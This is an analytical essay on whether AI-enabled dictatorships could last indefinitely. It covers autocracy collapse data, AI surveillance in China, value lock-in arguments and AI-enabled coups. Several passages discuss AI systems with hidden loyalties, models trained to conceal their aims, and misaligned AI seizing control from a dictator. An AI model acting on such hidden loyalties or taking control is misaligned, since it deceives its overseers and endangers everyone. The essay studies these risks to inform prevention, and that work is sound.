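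Old age has probably become a more important limit on how long dictators rule. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives are one possible reason, and better methods of holding on to power are another.

#### Coups and defection

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials who can turn against them. Around a third of autocracies end in a coup and around a quarter in an election, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. Coups are also the most common cause in the data going back to 1789, counting both those by soldiers and those by others, such as palace rivals.

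Coups have become much rarer. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* says that they accounted for as many as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent in the most recent years it covers, up to 2012. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute part of the decline to changes in Western foreign policy after the Cold War. They also note that military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but later made up less than 10 per cent. Since military regimes are the shortest-lived type, their decline would make the average autocracy last longer even if technology had no effect.

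#### Popular revolt

As coups declined, revolts became more important. The share of autocrats who lost power to mass protests, strikes or riots rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring. Among the long-serving leaders that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, revolts removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent.

A revolt rarely succeeds without some defection. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that visible splits in the elite encourage people to protest, and that the security forces are usually the ones who finally refuse to protect the leader or step in to remove him. They also think long-serving personal rulers who surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear are prone to mistakes as a result. So a government that could see every protester might still fall if its police stopped obeying, or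 if the ruler did not want to know what the police had seen.

The fall of a dictatorship does not always lead to democracy. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes made by insiders. They warn that these figures do not control for differences between the countries. Still, a regime that closes off every peaceful way to replace it may become less likely to end, and less likely to give way to democracy if it does.

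#### Change from within

The largest category in the data since 1789 is changes that the people in power directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic or granting a colony self-rule. Military coups come close behind. Deliberate liberalisation, which is counted separately, peaked around the end of the Cold War.

The collapse of communism shows how fast such changes can spread. Geddes and colleagues report that of the 16 communist countries in 1988, five ceased to exist within a few years and Afghanistan broke up among warlords. Five of the remaining ten democratised, and the old regime survived in the other five. The communist governments had large secret police forces, but some of their leaders gave up power without a serious fight.

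Economic trouble makes coups and uprisings more likely. Djuve and colleagues found that slow growth predicts both, while poverty is most closely linked to uprisings. Over longer periods, changes in technology can alter what people want from a government. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the spread of farming, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Nobody can put an annual rate on causes like these, but a regime would have to survive very many of them to last a million years.

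### What present AI surveillance does

The baseline comes mostly from the period before AI surveillance. The data used by Geddes and colleagues stop in 2010, before most police forces could buy useful facial recognition. AI surveillance might now help governments prevent revolts by finding opponents before they organise, and expose plots inside the government. Most of the good evidence on its effects comes from China and concerns ordinary citizens.

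*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, studied facial recognition within China. It combined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. This makes it hard to measure the purchases' effect, because the places with the most cameras also have the most unrest.

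Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition suppresses protest, because people are more likely to protest in good weather and no government controls it. They found that good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is the strongest evidence that the technology suppresses protest. But the purchases were not random, so areas that bought a lot may also have tightened control in other ways. News reports also miss some unrest, perhaps especially where control is tightest.

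Xu Xu's 2021 article *To Repress or to Co-opt?* examines how governments use information from an earlier generation of digital surveillance. Xu theorizes that dictators normally cannot tell who their enemies are, so they buy off the whole population with public goods. Once surveillance identifies the enemies, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing changes across Chinese counties that installed surveillance systems at different times. After installation, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

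These results have opposite implications for how long a regime lasts. Arresting organisers makes an uprising less likely in the short run, but worse services give more people a reason to revolt, and Djuve and colleagues' findings suggest that poverty is dangerous for rulers. Xu's study does not follow the counties long enough to show which effect is larger. It suggests, though, that surveillance can make a regime more severe even where it makes protest less common.

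The harshest known use of AI surveillance is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities built a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to the China Cables, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. Software on this scale lets a state consider far more suspects than its officers could find by themselves, though in Xinjiang people still had to investigate, arrest and guard them.

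Comparisons between countries bear more directly on whether regimes survive. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 article by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The regimes that survived used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. The article also put the typical duration of a dictatorship at about 10 years between 1946 and 2000, and at nearly 25 years in the period since.

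The decline of short-lived military regimes would produce some of the extra 15 years even without new technology. Rich and well-organised governments are also better able to buy surveillance systems and to survive without them. The collapse of 37 of the 91 regimes over those years implies a failure rate of at least about 3 per cent a year. If digital repression helps regimes survive, it had not yet brought the average failure rate anywhere near what a regime would need to last a thousand years.

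Older censorship software looks for forbidden words, so people can evade it with jokes, historical comparisons or deliberate misspellings. Newer systems can use language models to flag text by its meaning. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive material, including political satire and complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leak shows that somebody was building such a system, but not who used it or how well it worked.

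OpenAI described something similar in a February 2025 report on misuse of its models. It had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that, according to its makers, monitored social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 the company described another user, apparently linked to a government body, who had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs by comparing transport bookings with police records. These cases show that people want to use language models for surveillance. But OpenAI could not confirm every claim the users made, and nobody has published a study like *AI-tocracy* that measures the effect of language models on unrest.

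Language models could nevertheless remove a practical limit on surveillance. A state can record every conversation without having enough staff to listen to them all. East Germany's secret police had this problem with paper files and tape recordings, and a cheap model that reads and summarises everything would largely solve it. The cost of watching each citizen would fall sharply. The regime would not necessarily last longer, because officials would still have to decide how to act on the summaries, and other people would have to carry out those decisions.

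### Is the regime in scenario A permanent?

A regime that faces fewer protests does not necessarily last longer. If regimes have a 2.5 per cent chance of ending each year, half will be gone in 27 years. The effect of surveillance that worked perfectly against the threats it is designed for can be estimated by using the exits of long-serving leaders as a rough guide to how regimes end. Preventing every revolt would remove 24 per cent of the risk, which would lower the annual chance to 1.9 per cent and extend the 27 years to 36. Preventing every coup as well would lower the chance to about 1.65 per cent, and half would be gone in 42 years.

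Surveillance could also make the other endings less likely by discouraging reformers in the ruling party, catching foreign agents, and giving the ruler better information about the economy. Even if it prevented nine out of ten endings of every kind, the annual chance of a regime ending would be 0.25 per cent, half of the regimes would last about 280 years, and 8 per cent would last 1,000. To give a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, surveillance would have to prevent about 97 per cent of endings. No study of present technology comes close to showing an effect of that size, and the best ones measure only unrest and arrests over a few years.

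The effect could also be smaller than it looks. Opponents adapt, and as 80,000 Hours points out, new technologies can help a resistance share information. A ruler who relies on surveillance gives great power to the people who run it, and they know more than anyone else about the weaknesses of the rest of the elite. Today's systems need engineers, analysts, police and guards, so watching the public more closely does not free a ruler from depending on people who might refuse an order. An AI that could do all of their jobs could end that dependence.

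On present evidence, scenario A fails the permanence test. For a well-organised surveillance state with foreign neighbours, a 1 to 2 per cent chance of ending each year seems a reasonable guess, somewhat below the historical baseline. At that rate, it would have a 13 to 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Many of its citizens would live their whole lives under it, and the difference between a long tyranny and an endless one would hardly matter to them. For humanity as a whole, even an endless regime of this kind would be a serious harm but not an existential catastrophe, because its reach is small.

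## What it would take for a regime never to end

A state that relies on present-day surveillance still depends on people to run it, and some of them may refuse an order. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could end this dependence and remove the other historical causes of collapse. They think a regime could then pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

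The argument rests on two large assumptions, that AGI exists and that the regime is a dominant institution. Scenario D, in which one harsh regime rules the world with the help of AI, already meets the second. Finnveden and his co-authors ask only whether people who wanted such a regime could build one. They say little about whether anyone will, and they think some kinds of stability, such as lasting protection for human rights, might be good.

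### Preserving the founders' goals

Past rulers could not pass on their goals accurately. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader brought a different personality, state of health and level of competence, despite great efforts to keep the regime the same. Written instructions help, but they don't cover every new circumstance. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology has created.

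A digital mind could answer such questions. If whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain) becomes possible, a ruler could leave behind a copy of himself for later officials to consult. Otherwise, he could train an AGI by discussing thousands of difficult cases with it until it could predict his decisions. Finnveden and colleagues think this would work for simple or complicated goals, good or bad, such as enforcing one religion or keeping major decisions democratic.

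The stored mind must also survive without damage. Computers can protect data by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that differs from the majority. When a reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage this would take, Finnveden made a rough estimate, assuming that each bit (a 0 or 1) has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. At that rate, a bit would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged.

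Suppose a regime stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day. An error survives only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. A million gigabytes of data stored this way would have a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without an error, assuming that errors are independent and that someone keeps replacing worn-out machines. Keeping five such stores in different parts of the world would protect the data against fires and earthquakes, but would take 25 times the original storage. A reader wondered whether a regime that devoted 96 per cent of its storage to spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that the regime could reserve this method for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

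Spare copies also protect against most natural disasters, because only a worldwide disaster could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, the chance over a million years is about 63 per cent, so a million-year regime would have to be sturdier than humanity is today. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and AI systems running on nuclear power do not need crops.

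### Replacing people who might refuse

Coups need soldiers, and revolts rarely succeed unless the security forces split. If AI systems did the policing, fighting and administration, there would be nobody in these jobs to defect. If AI also produced the regime's energy and goods, strikes would not hurt it either.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

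All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and colleagues think AI could eventually become more dependable than human officials. Designers could build it without competing desires for status or survival, test it in simulated emergencies, and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly.

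They also think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, not something far more capable. With no competitors, it could use very slow and expensive safety methods. The AI's values would not have to match the ruler's exactly either. A ruler might prefer an AI that shared most of his aims to a long line of human successors, each of whom might change them further.

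### Preventing drift

An AI that starts out loyal may not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning may change its goals the way new experiences and arguments change people's goals. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the computer is working properly when the change happens.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The regime could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For a major decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and follow the majority. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more and block anything dangerous. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

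Voting among copies protects well against random mistakes but not against shared ones. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a disloyal conclusion. If the mistakes are independent, a majority of nine copies will go wrong about once in 80 million decisions. If the same argument misleads all nine, the vote will be unanimously wrong once in 100 decisions.

Wei Dai, commenting on *AGI and Lock-in*, imagined an AI finding an argument that seems to show a better way to achieve its civilisation's goal but actually exploits a flaw in reasoning shared by all the civilisation's AI systems. He did not see how anyone could build a filter to detect and block every such argument. Finnveden answered that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid its AI systems to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he said this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted that a regime could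 ban philosophy and still develop technology, because using new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

A sufficiently frightened regime could also stop technological progress. If nothing ever changed, its AI would have little to learn and few new cases to judge. But without new technology, the regime might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life, in one to two billion years. In scenario D, stopping all inquiry to protect the regime would make the outcome worse as well as more durable, because it would give up most of what the future could have contained.

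Dai wrote that if the only reliable method of lock-in destroyed 99 per cent of the future's value, knowing that would be more useful than knowing whether lock-in was technically possible. It might deter rulers who care about the far future, but it probably wouldn't deter a ruler who cares mainly about staying in power.

### Suppressing every rival

A dominant regime would have to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Finnveden and colleagues think this means controlling access to powerful weapons and preventing people from escaping into space, where they could build a rival civilisation. The regime might also have to suppress some ideas, but only those that could corrupt its AI, since public opinion would otherwise hardly matter.

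They argue that even constant surveillance would be affordable. When they wrote, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power probably comparable to that of a human brain, or almost $88,000 a year to watch one person continuously. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. If it fell tenfold each decade, watching one person would cost less than $100 a year after 30 years. Their main doubt is about computer security, because in a highly centralised world, unlike a divided one, a single hack might cause worldwide damage.

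MacAskill thinks a regime might eventually need little surveillance, because a dictator could fill the world with people who sincerely supported him. If most future minds are AI systems, their makers will choose what they want, and parents or governments may also be able to choose the preferences of human children. Scenario D might over time turn into a desired dystopia, which would be less frightening to live in and harder to escape.

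The table below matches the main causes of collapse to the measures that could remove them.

| Cause of collapse | What could remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A single regime with no outside rivals | The regime splits into competing parts |
| Death and succession | Rulers or AI systems that never age | The ruler changes his mind |
| Coups and defection | AI in place of soldiers, police and officials | The AI disobeys |
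| Popular revolt | Cheap surveillance and overwhelming force | A hack disables the system everywhere |
| Reform from within | Resets, votes among copies and limits on inquiry | One argument misleads every copy |
| New technology | A ban on research, or nothing important left to invent | A secret invention gives opponents an advantage |
| Natural disaster | Copies and power supplies in many places | A disaster destroys all of them |

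### How sure are Finnveden and his co-authors?

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing values and suppressing rivals solid. They are less sure about making AI loyal and keeping it loyal. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have identified every possible source of drift.

Their confidence also depends on how long the regime would have to last. They are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by never changing. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think trillion-year stability is more likely than not to be possible. More cautiously, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least about 20 per cent.

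That 20 per cent figure is a minimum probability that such stability is feasible once AGI exists, not the chance of an endless dictatorship. That chance also depends on whether AGI arrives, whether someone gains control of the world, and whether that person wants to fix the future permanently and succeeds.

The argument may be right, but it has less independent support than the number of writers repeating it suggests. Riedel (2021) set out an early version in *Value lock-in notes*, and *AGI and Lock-in* grew partly out of an unfinished report he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, relied on Riedel's notes for his account of lock-in, and MacAskill's discussion of AGI-based institutions summarises *AGI and Lock-in*. Formation Research agrees with the claim about error correction but notes that nobody has explicitly worked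 on it since.

### Becoming permanent in stages

A regime would not need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to secure the next 20 years, and they use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

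Whether the process makes a regime permanent depends on how quickly the risk of its falling shrinks. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. It has only about a 17 per cent chance of surviving 17 stages, which add up to more than a million years, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of falling also halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never ending.

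Even a regime that begins as fragile as an ordinary autocracy could last forever in this way. Autocracies have historically ended at a rate of about 2.5 per cent a year, which gives a 22 per cent chance of ending within the first 10 years. If that chance halved at each later stage, with each stage twice as long as the one before, the regime would have about a 62 per cent chance of never ending.

But past dictators also wanted to use each period in power to secure the next, and none has ruled permanently. Their methods did not keep making them safer, because they still aged and depended on other people. The idea of escape velocity therefore adds little to the argument unless AI can remove those limits. If it can, the idea explains why a regime might become permanent without ever deciding to.

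Rulers would have strong reasons to build much more stable institutions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up technological and social change so much that rulers might see as much upheaval in their own lifetimes as would normally take centuries. They would need such institutions merely to stay in power. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on AI systems, extending their rule from decades to millennia might take little extra effort.

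MacAskill thinks that events this century will reduce the uncertainty about the value of the long-run future by about a third, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is not very confident that the necessary technologies will arrive. He gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress caused by AI improving AI) begins within 10 years. These are personal judgements, and his estimate for the century covers good and mediocre outcomes as well as tyranny.

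### Competition and takeover

The economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, made in *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argues that immortality does not give anyone control of the world, because it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another. He adds that immortality does not keep values stable either. Cities, companies and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change a lot. Software can be copied forever, but it also changes and "consistently rots".

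Hanson's point about takeover is strong, but it mainly makes scenario D less likely to begin. Once a single regime rules the world, his point applies only if that regime later breaks up. That could happen if regional commanders, or AI systems running different continents, began to pursue separate aims. Settling distant star systems would make a breakup more likely, because messages between them would take years.

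Hanson's point about software is harder to answer than it looks, because error correction can keep a program's code unchanged, but the program may still stop working when the machines and society around it change. The regime must either update the program, which risks drift, or prevent those changes. Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards for updating the program and think preventing the changes is feasible. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values will be neatly separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on that separation, since they designed most of their safeguards for AI whose values are mixed up with everything else it knows.

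Hanson also expects any power that dominates Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. A billion years is most of the future if humanity stays on Earth, but only 0.1 per cent of it if civilisation lasts a trillion years in space. Aliens who destroyed the regime would also not necessarily restore humanity's prospects.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky had already named lock-in as a weak point in his series of essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thought advanced technology could remove several sources of change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by another, natural events and governments' limited ability to monitor people. He did not think the same of competition between societies, because advanced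 governments could still attack one another.

He gave several reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, the future might still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hard-working beings could end up controlling most of the resources, and a good future would then be lost even without a dictator.

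In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden agreed that rivalry between several powers could in practice prevent lock-in. He thought there was a real chance that one institution would dominate, or that the rivals would agree on a stable compromise, but admitted this was hard to argue for forcefully. The case for permanence is therefore much stronger for a regime that already rules the world, as in scenario D, than for one that still has rivals.

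Karnofsky also pointed out that, over long periods, a society that does not want lock-in will have many chances to change its mind. It has to avoid lock-in every time, because a few years under rulers who want it may be enough to make it permanent.

### Rulers who change their minds

A ruler who can live forever has unlimited time to reconsider. If there is a 1 per cent chance each century that he gives up power, there is about a 63 per cent chance that he will do so within 10,000 years, and it is almost certain that he will within a million. A very long life therefore makes a regime less likely to be permanent, provided the ruler can still change his mind and does not hand power to someone worse.

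MacAskill thinks a world dictator may well want to entrench his power permanently, though he accepts that one might give it up or think deeply about his values. He thinks such reflection becomes less likely under a dictatorship, because moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views, and a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees. MacAskill also thinks people may eventually have the technology to alter their own minds precisely enough to make a belief permanent. An ideological ruler might use it to prove his loyalty to the cause, or to make sure his commitment never weakened.

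Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create a permanent regime whose goals they could not later change. But a ruler could cause an existential catastrophe without making that choice, by keeping the power to change the regime and never using it. The longer the period, the more it matters whether he has given up that power.

Another hope is that careful thinking leads everyone to similar moral conclusions. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, an intelligent AI or ruler might eventually discover those truths. Finnveden and his co-authors take this possibility seriously and say that, if it is correct, institutions that keep investigating moral questions may be unable to preserve many different sets of values.

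The hope of moral convergence is weakest under a harsh regime, where people would need it most. It depends on free inquiry, which such a regime could forbid if it feared change. A ruler might also discover that cruelty is wrong without caring enough to stop. Moral convergence is therefore a better reason for optimism about scenario C, in which a comfortable world regime might have thoughtful rulers, than about scenario D.

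### Could a dictator rely on AI?

The most doubtful condition is loyal AI. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control other people. They also note that researchers have made many arguments that the alignment problem could be very difficult. A dictator who replaced his officials with AI under those conditions would understand the AI less well than he had understood the officials.

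A dictator would need extraordinarily reliable AI to rule permanently. Suppose his AI systems make one decision a day in which disloyalty would bring down the regime, and they fail once in a million times. The regime would then have only an even chance of lasting about 1,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the AI could fail no more than about once in 500 million decisions. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but a regime that survived smaller mistakes could learn from them and lower the rate.

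A dictator could arguably manage this in the end. A regime with no competitors could wait for decades and test each system more thoroughly than any company would. Finnveden and colleagues emphasise that it could also settle for less capable AI if that was easier to control.

However, a regime can wait in this way only once it is dominant. To win control of the world and hold it through the first years, it would have to use whatever AI existed at the time, probably in a hurry and against determined opponents. If that AI were unreliable, the dictator would have to either keep human soldiers and officials or trust the machines, and either group might overthrow him.

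Unreliable AI could weaken the regime in ways that help its subjects. AI police systems might refuse to fire on a crowd, or leak the regime's secrets to its opponents. After a few such failures, the ruler might bring back human guards, and the risks of coups and defection would return. Over time, these risks would give people a good chance of escaping the regime.

AI that disobeys a dictator might pursue its own goals rather than side with his victims, using the weapons and surveillance he gave it. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the likely result is misaligned AI ruling the world rather than a return to ordinary politics. The dictator would lose power, but humanity would not regain it. The AI might kill everyone, or keep people alive in worse conditions than the dictator imposed. In Formation Research's terms, an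 attempt at AI-enabled lock-in, in which people use AI to keep control, could end in AI-led lock-in, in which AI systems are in control.

An AI failure should therefore count towards the escape probability only if it leaves people free and able to recover.

Opponents might try to make such failures more likely. Formation Research suggests introducing errors into an AI that has taken control, forcing it to restart regularly, or designing it to stop working after a certain time. It admits that errors would probably make the AI less capable in general, and that built-in restarts would fail if the AI could redesign itself. A dictator would also want to remove such safeguards, so they would probably have to be in place before he took power and be very hard to remove afterwards.

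### Is the regime in scenario D permanent?

To never end, a regime would first need AI that can work without human engineers, soldiers and officials. Having no foreign rivals would help, but a regime with even a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would have almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Such a regime could still become permanent if it acquired dependable AGI before it fell. Suppose that each year it has a 2 per cent chance of falling and a 4 per cent chance of acquiring AI that would secure its rule forever. The chance that it gets the AI before it falls is about two in three. If a permanent regime again leaves a future worth 5, the expected loss on the day of the takeover is about 63 points. The takeover would count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50 per cent, even though the regime could not yet survive without human help.

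If the regime has AGI from the start, the outcome depends mainly on whether the AI stays loyal. The table below assumes that even if it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that the rulers eventually give up power and people recover. If the AI does not stay loyal, either people go free or the AI takes control and leaves a future that is also worth 5. All the probabilities are invented.

| Chance the AI stays loyal | Chance people go free if it does not | Escape probability | Expected loss | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
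|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 26% | about 70 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 100% | 46% | about 51 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 50% | 42% | about 55 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 75% | 62% | about 36 | No | No |

At the 50 per cent threshold, the verdict changes only if the AI is likely to fail and its failure is likely to set people free. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably loyal, which is some reason to expect the AI to fail. There is much less reason to expect that an AI that escaped a dictator's control would usually leave ordinary people in charge.

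At the 90 per cent threshold, the escape probability must be below about 5 per cent. Even perfectly loyal AI would not be enough in this example, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the rulers give up power. The rulers would have to be almost certain never to relent, perhaps because they had set AI to enforce rules they could no longer change.

On balance, if AI can do all the regime's essential work, scenario D passes the permanence test and the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold. It has not been shown to meet the 90 per cent threshold, because that would require more confidence that the AI will stay loyal and the rulers will not change than anyone can now justify. If the regime still depends on human staff, the catastrophe is recoverable only if the regime is likely to fall before it can replace them.

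## Judging a sudden seizure of power

In scenario B, a small group uses AI to seize the government of a superpower, while rival powers keep their own armies and their own AI. On the day of the coup, the group fails the reach test. If it never controlled more than a quarter of the future, the loss would be about 24 points out of 100, even if it ruled harshly and forever. The coup could still be an existential catastrophe, depending on what is likely to happen next, and in particular on whether the group could use the same AI to take over the rest of the world.

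### Why coups have needed so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, but as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), those battalions won because they could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters have therefore needed many other soldiers to stand aside, and afterwards they have needed officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Military coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

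Davidson and his co-authors ask what would happen if AI could do all of these people's jobs. They imagine systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when they wrote, but they thought it plausible that some would within five or ten years.

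With enough AI workers, a small group might no longer need to persuade a large workforce that its plans were acceptable. The research group Epoch estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips to do about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) AI workers, day and night. This range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even the lowest figure is about eight times the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

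### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely.

The simplest way to seize power suddenly would be to have AI systems that openly obey one leader. Military AI now follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for ensuring its actions are legal. If AI replaced those operators, nobody could refuse an unlawful order unless the AI could. Commanders may not want AI to have that power, especially in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires. A head of state would also have a respectable reason to demand obedience, since heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces. Armed forces are usually cautious about new weapons, but a war or the fear of one could rush them into using AI without proper safeguards.

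A less visible danger is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims. Davidson and colleagues say that the deception in such experiments is basic and easy to discover, and that it would now be very hard to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to change if AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would see how each new system was made. Outside inspectors might also have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. Detection methods will improve too, so it is unclear whether concealment or detection will have the advantage.

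The last condition is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones for national security. Within each developer, senior managers might keep the AI's most dangerous abilities to themselves, including breaking into military computers. As AI replaced research staff, fewer employees would know what those managers could do.

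Exclusive access is probably the most important of the three, because it makes the other two easier to achieve and harder for outsiders to detect. It also depends on the most disputed assumption, that AI will speed up its own development. A company a few months ahead might have a huge advantage if progress accelerates sharply. Otherwise, competitors will soon catch up, and 80,000 Hours thinks no developer could get and keep a large lead.

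### Who seizes power

The group in scenario B could be the existing government, the leaders of an AI company or part of the armed forces. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile based largely on work by Davidson and his co-authors, sorts the dangers in roughly this way. The distinction matters because each group has its own starting advantages and opponents.

A head of state can seize power most easily because he already commands the army and the civil service, so he can remove one restraint at a time without staging an obvious coup. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, he could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against his opponents, perhaps without changing any laws. He could also replace officials who might refuse orders or warn the public, including those who run elections.

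A company's leaders have no legal claim to command anyone, and the state can arrest them or take over their business. To seize power, they would need the state to have bought systems that were secretly loyal to them, or enough factories and robots to build their own force quickly and in secret. Governments notice private armies because building one has always taken many people and a long time. This route therefore requires AI to automate much of industry as well as office work, and it seems the least likely to succeed while several companies have similar abilities.

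A military faction has weapons from the beginning, but the rest of the armed forces can resist it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could help such a faction appear to have already won, which would weaken resistance because officers seldom oppose a coup they believe is certain to succeed. Creating this impression would be easier if most of the armed forces relied on the same AI system for advice. Military regimes have been the shortest-lived kind of autocracy, so a faction that seized power this way would have more to do before it was secure.

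A measure that restrains one of these groups can help another. Closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a coup by government officials easier.

### From one country to the whole future

Even a coup in the world's most powerful country would leave many important decisions in other hands. 80,000 Hours says there could still be "a long path" between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions about the future. Three things would have to happen along that path:

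- The AI stays loyal to the group, or to whoever comes out on top within it.
- The group defeats the people at home who still resist.
- It comes to dominate other countries, or gains lasting control of a large share of the future in some other way.

The group could fail at the first step even if its coup succeeds, because its AI might only be pretending to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues point out that somebody might unwittingly stage a coup with such AI and rule for a while before the AI takes over. A coup leader would struggle to prevent this, because most people oppose him and he cannot safely ask them to monitor his AI. If the AI really is loyal, the leader's allies are in danger instead. He needed them to gain power but could replace them with AI afterwards, so a coup by a small group might soon leave one person in charge.

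At home, the opposition might include army units that did not join the coup, regional governments and rival AI companies with their own data centres. A coup could also come long before full automation, when only part of the army had been automated and the country still needed its electricians and lorry drivers. A general strike could then do a great deal of damage, though it would not hurt the rulers of a fully automated country.

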